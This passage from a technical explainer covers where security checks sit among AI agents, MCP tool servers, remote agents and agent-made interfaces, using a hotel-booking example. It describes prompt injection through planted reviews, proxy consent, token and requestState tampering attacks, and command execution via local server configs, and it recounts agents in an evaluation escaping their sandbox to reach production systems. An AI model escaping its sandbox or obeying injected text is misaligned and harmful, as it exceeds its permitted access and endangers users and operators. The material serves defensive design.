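# Security boundaries between AI agents, tools and agent-generated interfaces

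## Who sends, who receives, and where a check can sit

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Many actions are requests to software that someone else operates, such as a room database, a mail service or another company's agent. Agents also send forms, buttons and charts for people to view and click. Each of these messages is a request for another party to run or show something. A security boundary separates parties that have no reason to trust each other completely, and an enforcement point is where a program allows or blocks a request. Designers of agent systems have to decide whether the enforcement point belongs to the party that sends a request or the party that would act on it.

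The user works in a host, an application such as a chat program or code editor that runs the agent or contacts it and displays its output. A tool server is a program that offers the agent functions to call. Hosts connect to tool servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current revision dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation to itself, opens a separate connection to each server and passes along only the context that server needs. A remote agent is one that another team or company runs. The usual standard for handing it a task is Agent2Agent (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that the remote agent is opaque, meaning the caller cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan.

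Interfaces reach the screen in two main ways. With A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), the agent describes an interface as data and the application draws it from its own components. With MCP Apps, an extension of MCP, a tool server supplies a finished web page and the host displays it in a confined frame.

### One hotel booking

Suppose a user asks a travel application to find and book a room in Lisbon for two nights, at most €150 a night. The travel application is the host. Its agent calls a function named search_rooms on a tool server run by a hotel-search company, and gets back a list of rooms with guest reviews written by strangers. The agent picks a room at €145 a night and calls hold_room. The server returns a hold number, h-48213. This is a state handle, an identifier that the agent passes back later to continue earlier work. The application's agent then sends the hotel's own booking agent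 a task over A2A, asking it to turn hold h-48213 into a reservation. The hotel's agent needs a guest name and a payment, so a form appears in the travel application. The user fills it in and presses "Pay €290", which sends a new request to the hotel.

| Message | Receiver | What the receiver can check before acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's proposed call to search_rooms or hold_room | Host | Whether the user allowed this tool; whether to show the arguments and ask first |
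| The call itself, over MCP | Tool server | Who is calling, what that caller may do, whether the arguments make sense, how many calls came before |
| The tool server's query to its room database | Database | Whether the tool server's account may read or change these records |
| Rooms, reviews and the hold number | Host | Whether the result has the promised format; whether to pass it to the model |
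| The task "turn h-48213 into a reservation", over A2A | Hotel's agent | Who is calling, and whether the hold belongs to that caller |
| The hotel's reply | Host | Whether it answers a task the host opened; whether to pass it to the model |
| The payment form | Host | Whether the application permits each component or, for a web page, what the frame lets it do |
| The press on "Pay €290" | Host, then hotel's agent | Whether a person pressed it; whether the price and the hold still stand |

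The first row is easy to overlook. A language model produces only text. When it "calls" search_rooms, it writes a structured request, and ordinary code in the host reads that text and either sends the real call or doesn't. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts attacks by where separation first breaks down, calls this the agent-execution boundary and says it fails when a system treats model output as ready to run.

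The host receives from the model and sends to the tool server. A pop-up reading "Allow search_rooms?" can stop a misled model, but it doesn't protect a tool server from a host that may be untrustworthy.

### Receiver-side enforcement

Receiver-side enforcement means that the party which would run or display something decides whether to do so, by its own rules, and treats the message as a request. This can be put a little more exactly. Let P(c) be the set of actions that the receiver's policy currently grants to caller c, where the receiver has itself established who c is. Let D(m) be the set of actions that the message m declares. The receiver then carries out nothing outside

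P(c) ∩ D(m).

If the message declares nothing, P(c) is the only limit. Suppose the hotel grants the travel application the right to confirm and change bookings, and a message arrives declaring "confirm" and "refund". The hotel may confirm the booking, but it may not issue a refund, because its policy doesn't include that right, or change the booking, because the message didn't declare it.

The rule that a declaration can narrow permission but never widen it comes from AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by an open project on agent identity. If receivers treated declarations as grants of permission, a caller could gain authority just by declaring it. AGNTCY also asks the receiver to compare the declaration with the work it is actually doing, and to refuse or pause when the work exceeds what was declared.

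Identifiers such as the hold number need the same treatment. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, tells teams that run tool servers to check ownership against the caller's identity on their own side, on every call. The model and anything that reads its output can see h-48213 and pass it on. The number only identifies the hold, so the server has to use its own records to decide whether the caller may touch it.

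The tool server receives the search_rooms call, and the host receives the rooms and reviews that come back. The server's precautions about its callers don't protect the host from what the server returns. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets duties for both, but the host's are mostly weaker. Servers "must" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Hosts "should" ask the user before sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, and validate results before the model reads them. Hosts "must" distrust the labels a server attaches to its own tools unless they trust the server, but validating strangers' reviews before they reach the model is only a "should".

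With the payment form, the host is again the receiver. Under A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), the host keeps a catalogue of components and functions. When an agent asks the host to run a function, the host's renderer looks it up in the catalogue and must refuse if the function is not listed, or if it requires a user's click and there was none. When the user presses the button, the hotel becomes the receiver. The request comes from a screen the hotel does not control, so the hotel cannot rely on the price in the form and has to look up the price it quoted. In the exchange between agents, A2A lets the hotel's agent reject the task or pause it until someone supplies authorisation.

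A check that only the sender makes can fail to protect the receiver if the sender is compromised or escapes its restrictions. AGNTCY recounts an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with a legitimate goal, solving a security benchmark, exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox, got onto the internet and reached production systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The sandbox was a sender-side control. Once the agents were outside it, only the controls of the systems they reached could stop them. Those controls also failed to keep the agents out of production systems, so moving a check to the receiver does not guarantee that it will work.

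Malfunctions are more common than attacks. Kearns reports a GitHub workflow whose only job was to scan local file changes. In a single run, without any attack, the agent called a repository-search tool 342 times, which was 58 percent of all its tool calls, though the job didn't involve that tool. A rate limit at the server caps such calls whatever their cause, and the server's operator can set one without understanding the agent.

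Someone can also impersonate the travel application by writing a short program that sends requests straight to the tool server. This bypasses any check in the application's code, and the server cannot detect that the check was skipped. User consent has the same weakness, because the server cannot tell whether anyone saw a prompt. Another part of the Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

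The sender's check is still useful because the host has the conversation and can ask the user a question. A tool server that receives a request for a room in Lisbon cannot determine whether the user wanted Lisbon.

### Two old principles and a confused compiler

These problems are about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes how shared computers should protect the information they store. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, two of which matter most here.

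The principle of complete mediation states that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. In the booking, the user might withdraw the travel application's permission after the hold and before the payment. If the hotel service reuses the result of its earlier check, it will take the payment without the user's permission.

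Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's example is the military "need-to-know" rule. Their earlier airline example, which shows that users of a shared system should not always have the same authority, also fits the principle. A reservation agent may make bookings, and cancel them for people he can name. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. For tool servers, the principle favours narrow functions. Kearns would split a single manage_cart tool, which creates, edits, empties and checks out a basket, into four, partly because one broad tool makes it less clear what a call may do.

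Neither principle specifies whose authority the check should examine, and Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) shows what can go wrong as a result. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Hardy's team gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing data.

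The operating system, as the receiver, checked whether the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, which it did. Checking whether the user had permission would have been more useful. According to Hardy, the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and could not specify which one a request relied on. That makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

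Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fall short. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, since writing elsewhere was a useful feature. It could not refuse SYSX by name, because the name did not exist when the code was written and a few people had legitimate reasons to write there. Blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected. The team added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon met programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may use the object they name. If users must supply a capability for the output file, they cannot direct output to the billing file, because they never had a capability for it.

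In the hotel booking, the tool server is in the compiler's position. Its account at the room database can probably change any hold, because it serves every customer. If a caller supplies another guest's hold number and the tool server passes it on, the database accepts the request because the account is valid, so the check in the third row of the table offers no protection. Only the tool server has both the caller's identity and the details of what its own account can do, so it has to check that the caller owns the hold. Enforcement at the receiver alone would not have protected Tymshare, because the receiver also has to judge a request by the authority of the party it is made for.

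Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. It turns the agent itself into a confused deputy. One of the Lisbon reviews could contain a sentence directing the agent to a different hotel, or asking it to include the guest's passport details in the next message. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so the request and the attacker's text reach it as "the same kind of tokens", as lecture slides from UT Austin put it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The NCSC doubts that training a model to prefer instructions over data can solve the problem, because the underlying technology does not distinguish the two.

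Most services use access tokens to identify on whose behalf a call is made. A token is a credential, usually a long string sent with the request, that allows use of a service within stated limits. An authorisation server issues it, typically after the user logs in and agrees. The limits include a scope (search rooms, hold rooms), an expiry time and an audience, which is the one service that should accept the token. MCP's rules require tool servers to check the audience. Most tokens work for anyone who has them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or the issuer revokes it. AGNTCY points out that the ordinary issuing process doesn't tie a token to a particular task, so a token that lets the travel agent hold the room in Lisbon would also let it hold forty others.

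### What the browser already enforces

If the payment form is a web page that the hotel's company wrote, the host has to load that company's code next to the user's data. Browsers have long done this with outside code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the web as probably the most popular platform for loading outside code on the fly, and lists the barriers that confine that code.

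Browsers separate web content by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port in a web address. The travel application and the hotel's website have different origins. Under the same-origin policy, the browser stops a script running in one origin from reading the pages and stored data of another. The policy would not protect the travel application if it pasted the hotel's page directly into its own, because the hotel's scripts would then run with the travel application's origin and could read whatever that application can read.

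An iframe avoids this by embedding one web page inside another while keeping the two separate. If the iframe is sandboxed, the browser by default also turns off scripts, forms and pop-ups in the embedded page and treats the page as having its own origin, which matches no other. The outer page can then choose which abilities to restore. For a payment form, the travel application would have to restore at least scripts or form submission, but it could still keep the form from accessing the application's cookies and the rest of the screen.

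A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules, delivered with a page, that specifies which addresses the page may load scripts, images and other material from, and which addresses its scripts may contact. If the policy listed only the hotel's payment service, the browser would block any attempt by a script in the form to send card details to another address. The browser decides by comparing the address with the list, so the script's code and the purpose of the request don't matter.

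### The layers that agents lack

Browsers and operating systems can enforce such boundaries because their software is layered, and a program has to use a defined interface to get anything from the layer below. An Android app has to request a protected service from the system, which then checks the app's permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agentic systems lack this structure because an agent goes directly from a plain-language request to using tools. A policy applied only at the final step, the tool call, can leave gaps.

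An agent's final action may be too low-level to write rules about. An agent that operates a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and "do not cancel bookings" can't be expressed as a rule about where the pointer may go. The research system ceLLMate instead checks the HTTP messages the browser sends, where a cancellation can be recognized whatever clicks led to it. Two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent first write its plan as code, so that ordinary program analysis can examine the plan before it runs.

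Another difficulty is that no one can write the policy in advance. A developer can state what an app needs because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's task depends on what the user just typed. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. Least privilege would give the agent access to that issue, write access to its comment box, and nothing more. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text from the page that could distort any attempt to work them out. Wiping the agent's memory between tasks would be safe, but it would also erase everything useful the agent had learned.

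Christodorescu and colleagues' deepest objection concerns the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must behave correctly for all the other protections to work. In a conventional system, this base consists of hardware and code that behave predictably, but in many agents it includes the language model. Even if a monitor refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1 percent. They think provable defences may be impossible on such a base.

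All of this matters most for checks made inside or right next to the agent. A tool server is an ordinary program, so when it receives a call that names hold_room, it can apply a fixed rule to that name without consulting a model. This advantage is smaller when the receiver is another agent. AGNTCY notes that an A2A message has no field for the operation the caller wants. The hotel's agent must therefore infer the operation from free text, so it has the missing-layer problem too.

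Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, are more hopeful about building the layers. They treat the model like an operating system's user, who is untrusted, and the program that runs the model like the kernel, which mediates every request. They tested four open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, against that standard. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single context for the model. They also enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code has the same privileges as the check. Pirch and colleagues judge that established operating-system techniques would mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some of what these agents do remains insecure by design. The two papers conflict less than their tone suggests, because Christodorescu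 and colleagues worry about a model that has to enforce the rules, and Pirch and colleagues would not have the model enforce them.

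## How a remote MCP server decides whether to act on a request

A remote tool server receives calls over the internet from programs its operator has never dealt with. It can't apply its rules about who may do what until it knows who is calling and on whose behalf. MCP uses OAuth 2.1 for this, the latest draft of the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. OAuth distinguishes four parties. In the Lisbon booking, the user is the resource owner, the travel application is the client (the program asking for access), and the hotel-search company's tool server is the resource server. The fourth party, the authorisation server, logs the user in, asks for consent and issues the access token. Even if one company runs both servers, the authorisation server decides only what goes into a token, and the tool server decides whether to act on a call that carries it.

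Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a remote server that requires no login can still conform to MCP. The document covers only servers that hosts reach over HTTP, the web's request protocol. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its local settings instead.

### One authorised call

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how an assistant fetches a document from a file store it has never contacted before. The travel application goes through the same steps.

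The application starts by calling search_rooms with no token. The server returns status 401, HTTP's code for a missing or invalid credential, and the address of a metadata document. That document lists the authorisation servers whose tokens the tool server accepts. The application picks one and fetches its metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and requesting tokens. Ordinary code does this, so the login address doesn't depend on the model's output. However, the application fetches addresses that an unfamiliar server supplied, which carries a risk of server-side request forgery.

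Next the application has to identify itself to an authorisation server that may have no record of it. Under the method MCP now prefers, the application's client ID is a web address where its developer publishes a description of it, called a Client ID Metadata Document. The authorisation server fetches this document when the request arrives. Dissanayaka stresses that this identifies a client without showing that it is trustworthy, so the authorisation server still needs a policy on which clients to accept. If a client receives the login result on the user's own computer, another local program can impersonate it, and the document alone cannot prevent this.

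The application then generates a random secret, v, and opens the login page in the user's browser. It sends SHA-256(v), a one-way hash of the secret, along with the name of the tool server it wants to call and the scopes it needs. The user logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the application with an authorisation code, and the application exchanges the code for a token by sending it with v. The authorisation server hashes v and compares the result with the hash it received earlier. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it, because they don't have v. This technique is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and an MCP host must refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't support it.

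Before the host application sends an authorisation code anywhere, it checks who issued the code. A host may use dozens of tool servers with different authorisation servers. In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorisation server gets the host to send it a code that an honest one issued. To prevent this, the host records the expected issuer before login and compares it, character by character, with the issuer named in the response. The protection is incomplete because authorisation servers "should" name themselves in the response but don't have to. If a server doesn't name itself and hasn't advertised that it will, the host proceeds without the check.

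The application now has a token and repeats its call. It must send the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address. The tool server must validate the token before processing the request.

| What the tool server checks | A failure in the booking | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | The token comes from an authorisation server the hotel-search company doesn't accept | 401 |
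| Audience | The authorisation server issued the token for a weather service | 401 |
| Expiry | The token ran out an hour ago | 401 |
| Scope | The token permits searching, but the call is hold_room | 403, ideally with the scope needed |

After a 403, the host can ask the user to grant more scopes. It adds the scopes the server has just named to the ones it requested before, then starts another login for the combined set. If it had {search} and the server requires {hold}, it requests {search, hold}. This lets an application start with few scopes, but the process never removes any.

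A token that passes all four checks shows that the user agreed to a kind of action at some point. The agent may be making its hundredth call under that consent, for something the user didn't foresee. OAuth can't judge whether the user still wants the action, so Dissanayaka leaves that to the software around the agent. The token also doesn't show whether hold h-48213 belongs to this caller.

### Tokens for other services

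The audience check is easy to skip, because a token for another service can be genuine, unexpired and from a trusted issuer. Suppose the user has also connected a weather server that has a dishonest operator and uses the same authorisation server as the hotel-search company. The travel application has to send that operator a token with each weather request. If the hotel-search server didn't check the audience, the operator could send it the same token and hold rooms in the user's name.

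Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token not issued for it. Hosts must name the intended server whenever they request a token, but this binds the token to that server only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Otherwise, the tool server must confirm in another way that the token was issued for it, or refuse the call.

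A tool server must not forward the caller's token to another service either. If the hotel-search server needs a payment company's service to take a deposit, it must get a separate token from the payment company's authorisation server, even though forwarding the traveller's token would save a login. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this forwarding token passthrough and gives several reasons against it. If the payment company accepts the traveller's token directly, callers can bypass the hotel-search server and its rate limits. The payment company's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong party. A thief with a stolen token could also extract data through a server that forwards tokens without checking them.

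Dissanayaka presents this rule as a structural defence against the confused deputy. The rule stops one token from working at every service in a chain. But the tool server then makes the second call with its own authority, as Hardy's compiler did, so it still has to check which customer each request concerns.

### The attack on an MCP proxy

Some tool servers are proxies for another company's service, such as a calendar service. Hosts log in to the proxy, and the proxy logs in to the calendar service. The proxy identifies itself with a single fixed client ID for all hosts, so the calendar service can't distinguish the travel application from any other program that uses the proxy.

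*Security Best Practices* describes an attack that works when three other conditions hold: the proxy lets any program register as a client, the calendar service leaves a cookie in the user's browser recording that the user approved the proxy, and the proxy never asks the user to approve individual clients.

The user first connects an honest application through the proxy and approves the proxy on the calendar service's consent screen. Later, an attacker registers a program with the proxy, using a return address the attacker controls, and persuades the user to click a link that starts a login for that program. The user's browser still has the calendar service's cookie recording the approval of the proxy, so the service skips the consent screen. The proxy receives the calendar service's code, then creates its own code and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the proxy's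 code for a token and can use the calendar as the user.

This attack works because the user consented to one program and the proxy applied that consent to another. None of the checks described so far would catch it. The attacker's program started the login, so it can supply the secret PKCE requires. The issuer is correct, and the proxy did issue the token for use at the proxy.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask for the user's consent itself before it sends the user on to the calendar service. Its consent page must name the client, list the access it wants and show the address to which the proxy will send the result. The proxy keeps a list of approved clients for each user, and it must reject a return address that differs at all from the registered one. Other websites must not be able to embed the page, since they could trick the user into unknowingly clicking "approve". The proxy also ties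 each login to a browser with a random value in a cookie. It must set that cookie only after the user approves, because otherwise a crafted request can skip the consent page.

This shows the user a decision that the cookie had hidden, but the user still has to read the page. An attacker can name their program "Travel Assistant", and then the return address is the only visible clue.

The final specification requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for each client that registered itself. It also deprecates self-registration in favour of metadata documents. The switch may not remove the problem, since anyone can publish such a document, and a proxy that accepted them all without asking the user would seem to be exposed in the same way.

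### How the authorisation rules grew

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, assumed that most servers ran on the user's machine. ddidentity's *MCP Authentication* explains that this left companies with no standard way to protect a server shared over a network. The second revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), added authorisation, and each revision since has made it stricter.

| Revision | Main change to authorisation | Problem addressed |
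| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Optional OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over HTTP | Remote servers had no common way to identify callers |
| June 2025 | Tool servers publish which authorisation servers they use; tokens are for one audience | Hosts had no standard pointer to the right login; a token could work at the wrong server |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents; PKCE with SHA-256 compulsory | Hosts and servers often had no earlier relationship; thieves could redeem stolen codes |
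| July 2026 | Hosts check the issuer of a login response and keep separate credentials for each issuer; self-registration deprecated | Mix-up attacks; reuse of credentials at the wrong authorisation server |

According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, audience-bound tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025, though people often mistake them for a July 2026 innovation. Will Johnson, a developer advocate at the login company Auth0, says the November 2025 revision let agents request permissions as they need them. Before that, they tended to request everything up front.

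In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance titled *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. It describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services, already in production systems across several industries. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, its main warning is that adoption has outpaced the safeguards. The guidance came out one day before the maintainers locked the release candidate for the July revision, so it assessed a protocol that still had sessions.

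Counts of exposed servers support the warning. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet on 28 April 2026, at 8,758 addresses. Of these, 687 advertised control over a system, such as running commands, and the largest category, with 1,776 services, included direct database queries. A reachable service may still require a login, but GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* found more than 2,000 servers that didn't. Some of those may be harmless, such as a server that provides a public timetable, but a server that runs commands should require a login.

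Censys also found that 89.4 percent of the services used the March 2025 version of the specification, which predates the audience requirement. Two newer versions were out by then. The true share could be lower, because servers that support several versions may have answered the scan using an old one. Even so, new rules in the specification can take a long time to reach the servers people use.

### What the July 2026 revision removed

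Until July 2026, a host and server exchanged setup messages when they connected, and the server could assign the host a session ID to send with every later request. A busy service runs many copies of its server program behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. With sessions, either the load balancer had to send all of a host's requests to the same copy, or the copies had to share a store of sessions.

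The new revision of the protocol has no initial handshake and no session. Each request carries its protocol version and the host's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. According to the announcement of the final release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this was among the changes developers had requested most.

The server can still identify the caller, because every request already had to include the access token. Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out that the session wasn't necessarily the source of identity or authorisation. But developers who relied on it for either, perhaps by checking the user once and then accepting the session ID, now have to write the missing check.

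The server should take the caller's identity only from the verified token, not from the descriptive data in each request. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis from the security company Akamai, warn that a client can put anything in that data, including a claim to be an authenticated administrator. The server may use these unsigned fields to choose a message format.

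#### When the headers and the body disagree

An HTTP request has headers, which are short labelled lines, followed by a body with the full content. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now requires hosts to repeat the method and tool name from the body in the headers. Gateways, which filter traffic on its way to a server, can then route or limit calls without reading the body.

Because the request names the tool in both its header and its body, the two can disagree. Suppose the hotel-search company's gateway lets a partner call search_rooms but not hold_room. The partner sends a request whose header names search_rooms and whose body names hold_room. The gateway reads the header and lets the request through, and the server reads the body and holds a room.

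Any server that processes the body must compare it with the headers and reject a mismatch with status 400 and error code −32020. Zavodchik and colleagues list this kind of confusion among the revision's new attack surfaces, and the rule deals with it if the server complies. Older versions don't have the rule, so gateways that base their policy on headers should refuse requests that use those versions.

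Zavodchik and colleagues raise another problem that this comparison doesn't solve. A server's developer can ask hosts to copy selected tool arguments into headers as well. If one of those arguments is a password or passport number, every gateway and logging system along the route can record it.

### State handles and long-running tasks

Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls relies on state handles such as h-48213. A handle appears in the conversation, so it may end up in a shared transcript or a support ticket.

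Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, concludes that a handle planted or read through prompt injection is "a valid credential". Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, likewise writes that whoever has the string can gain access. That is true only of a server that breaks the rules. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each piece of state under the pair

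(user ID, handle),

with the user ID taken from the verified token. If someone else presents h-48213, the server looks under that person's ID and finds nothing. The same lookup defeats a planted handle that belongs to the attacker. It doesn't help when injected text persuades the user's own agent to misuse the user's own hold, because the caller and the owner are then the same.

Handles should also be hard to guess, and h-48213 is too easy. Five digits allow 100,000 values, so someone making 100 attempts a second could try them all in about 17 minutes. A random 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a server binds handles to users, an attacker gains nothing by guessing another user's handle. But a server with no login has no user ID to bind handles to, so only their randomness keeps one visitor from reaching another's state.

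Long-running work raises the same issue. Under an extension called Tasks, a server can answer a call with a task handle, which the host uses later to check progress, supply more input or cancel. The maintainers removed an earlier command for listing tasks because, without sessions, the server had no safe way to decide which tasks to show. Kale says a task should belong to an identity rather than a connection, so a server should check the owner each time someone asks about a task or tries to cancel it. The server should also limit the resources each owner can use because, as Zavodchik and colleagues note, a client can start a resource-intensive task with one request that takes little effort to send, then disconnect.

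### The requestState sample

Sometimes a tool needs more input halfway through a call. Servers used to keep a connection open while they waited for it. Now the server ends the call by returning a request for the input and a string called requestState, which records the call's progress. The host collects the input and repeats the call with both the input and the string, so any copy of the server can continue the work.

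The maintainers of Model Context Protocol illustrated this in their release-candidate announcement with a tool that asks "Delete 3 files?". The sample's requestState is a 44-character string that looks scrambled but is only base64, a way of writing data in plain letters and digits that anyone can reverse. It decodes to

`{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`

A host must return this string unchanged, but a malicious one can decode it, edit it and encode it again. It could change the step from 1 to 2, so that the server proceeds as if the user had already confirmed. It could also replace "a" with another file, so that the user approves deleting three files and the server deletes a different set. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives almost the same example, in which the client skips the confirmation and substitutes a system file for the three named.

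A server can detect such edits with a keyed checksum called an HMAC. It keeps a secret key k and sends the state s together with the tag

t = HMAC(k, s).

When a state s′ comes back with a tag t′, the server computes HMAC(k, s′) and rejects the request unless the result equals t′. Changing a single character of the state changes the correct tag, and the client can't calculate the new one without k. Authenticated encryption (AEAD) also detects tampering, and it hides the state, which an HMAC leaves readable.

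A valid tag shows that the server wrote the state, but not which user it wrote it for. Suppose Ana's host receives the sealed state and Ben finds a copy in a shared log. He logs in with his own account and sends Ana's state to the server. The tag is correct, and if the server continues from step 1, it deletes Ana's files at Ben's request. The server can prevent this by putting Ana's identity inside the sealed state and comparing it with the user in Ben's token.

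The final rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), require servers to treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it, but they are stricter about some misuses than others.

| Misuse of the sample | Protection | Final specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the step or the files | HMAC or authenticated encryption | Must, if the state affects authorisation, access to resources or business logic |
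| Using another person's state | User's identity inside the sealed state | Should |
| Using the state long afterwards | Short expiry time inside the sealed state | Should |
| Attaching the state to a different call | Digest of the original request inside the sealed state | Should |
| Using the state twice | A record kept by the server | Must, where the state may work only once |

The specification recommends binding the state to the user but does not require it. A server that leaves out this binding can conform to the specification and still delete Ana's files for Ben, unless it checks again when it resumes that the caller is allowed to delete them. This second check follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. It makes sense even with a perfect seal, because Ana might have lost access to the files while the question was on her screen.

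Sealing the state also doesn't prove that Ana answered, since her host could write "yes" without showing her anything. The seal protects only decisions the server made earlier, such as which files the request covers or whether the caller passed a permission check.

### Did the revision move security work to implementers?

Zavodchik and colleagues complain that decisions the protocol used to enforce now fall to each server's developers. The specification calls for them to verify returned state, for example, but doesn't prescribe a format for doing so. Körbächer lists the choices that remain: an encoding, a way to manage keys, a size limit and a policy on repeated use. With so many choices, some developers will make mistakes. Every copy of the server also needs the right keys, and the protocol doesn't limit how many questions a server can ask.

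Still, the critics disagree about how much protection was lost with the removal of session IDs. Pik's comparison treats the old session ID as tied to a network address, an encrypted connection or a user, and the new handle as tied to nothing. Zavodchik and colleagues count the removal as a gain, because attackers sought session IDs to impersonate users. If a stolen ID was enough to impersonate someone, careful servers already had to check the user separately. Since the revision, a server can also no longer prompt users unless it is handling a request from the host.

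Pik's complaint about files is weaker. She argues that the revision abolished Roots, which she says kept agents inside approved folders. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), Roots is deprecated but remains fully functional, with at least twelve months before any removal. Körbächer describes Roots as a way for a server to ask which folders the host exposed or recommended. A server that ignored the answer could still read whatever the operating system allowed.

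The maintainers made the change mainly for scale, but they also defend making state visible to the model. A model that can see a handle can pass it between tools and reason about it, which it couldn't do with an ID hidden in a header. Pik and Kale object to this visibility. Both sides are right about its effects, since it makes agents more capable but also gives a carelessly built server more ways to leak a handle that works like a password.

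The new way of asking questions also has a security benefit. Supabase, a database company, already ran its tool server without sessions, so it couldn't easily ask users to confirm an action. In the release announcement, its head of product says its tools will now be able to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

Shared software can also take over some of the developer's work. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents a component of the official Python toolkit that seals every outgoing state and verifies every state that comes back, so the developer's code handles only state that the server wrote. This removes the most dangerous mistake in the sample, but the developer still has to decide whether an action may happen twice and whether the caller may access the files.

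Zavodchik and colleagues and Pik wrote before the final release, so they were predicting mistakes rather than reporting attacks. They also work for companies that sell protection against these risks. Their predictions are plausible, but they are not a good reason to bring sessions back. The specification now only recommends that servers with a login bind handles and returned state to the user. Requiring all of them to do so would address more of the complaint than bringing sessions back.

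## Who decides which local tool servers may start

Many tool servers run on the user's computer, where they can read files, query a database or control a browser. The token checks that protect remote servers don't apply to local ones. A local server is a program that the host starts, so the main decision is whether to start it.

The host keeps a list of local servers in a configuration file, often named `mcp.json`. Each entry contains a command, such as `python`, and its arguments, such as `myapp.py`. To start a server, the host has the operating system run that command as a new process. The host and server then exchange messages over the server's standard input and output, the plain text channels that nearly every program has. MCP calls this the stdio transport. By default, the new process has the user's rights, so it can read the user's documents and saved keys and connect to the internet.

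OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how MCP's official software libraries run the command that a developer passes them to start a local tool server. If the program is a tool server, the library returns a connection to it. If not, the library returns an error, but only after the program has run. If the command deleted the user's files, the host would receive an error as if a server had failed to connect.

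Anyone who can write an entry can therefore choose a program to run with the user's rights. This is harmless when users write the entries themselves, since they could run the same programs anyway, but dangerous when a website visitor can write one through a form or an agent can write one after reading an attacker's text. An entry doesn't record who wrote it, so the host can't distinguish these cases by reading the file.

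### What OX Security tested

OX Security, which sells tools for finding software flaws, published its research in April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent whose settings let developers add their own stdio server. They then looked for the same pattern elsewhere, made more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers, and ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

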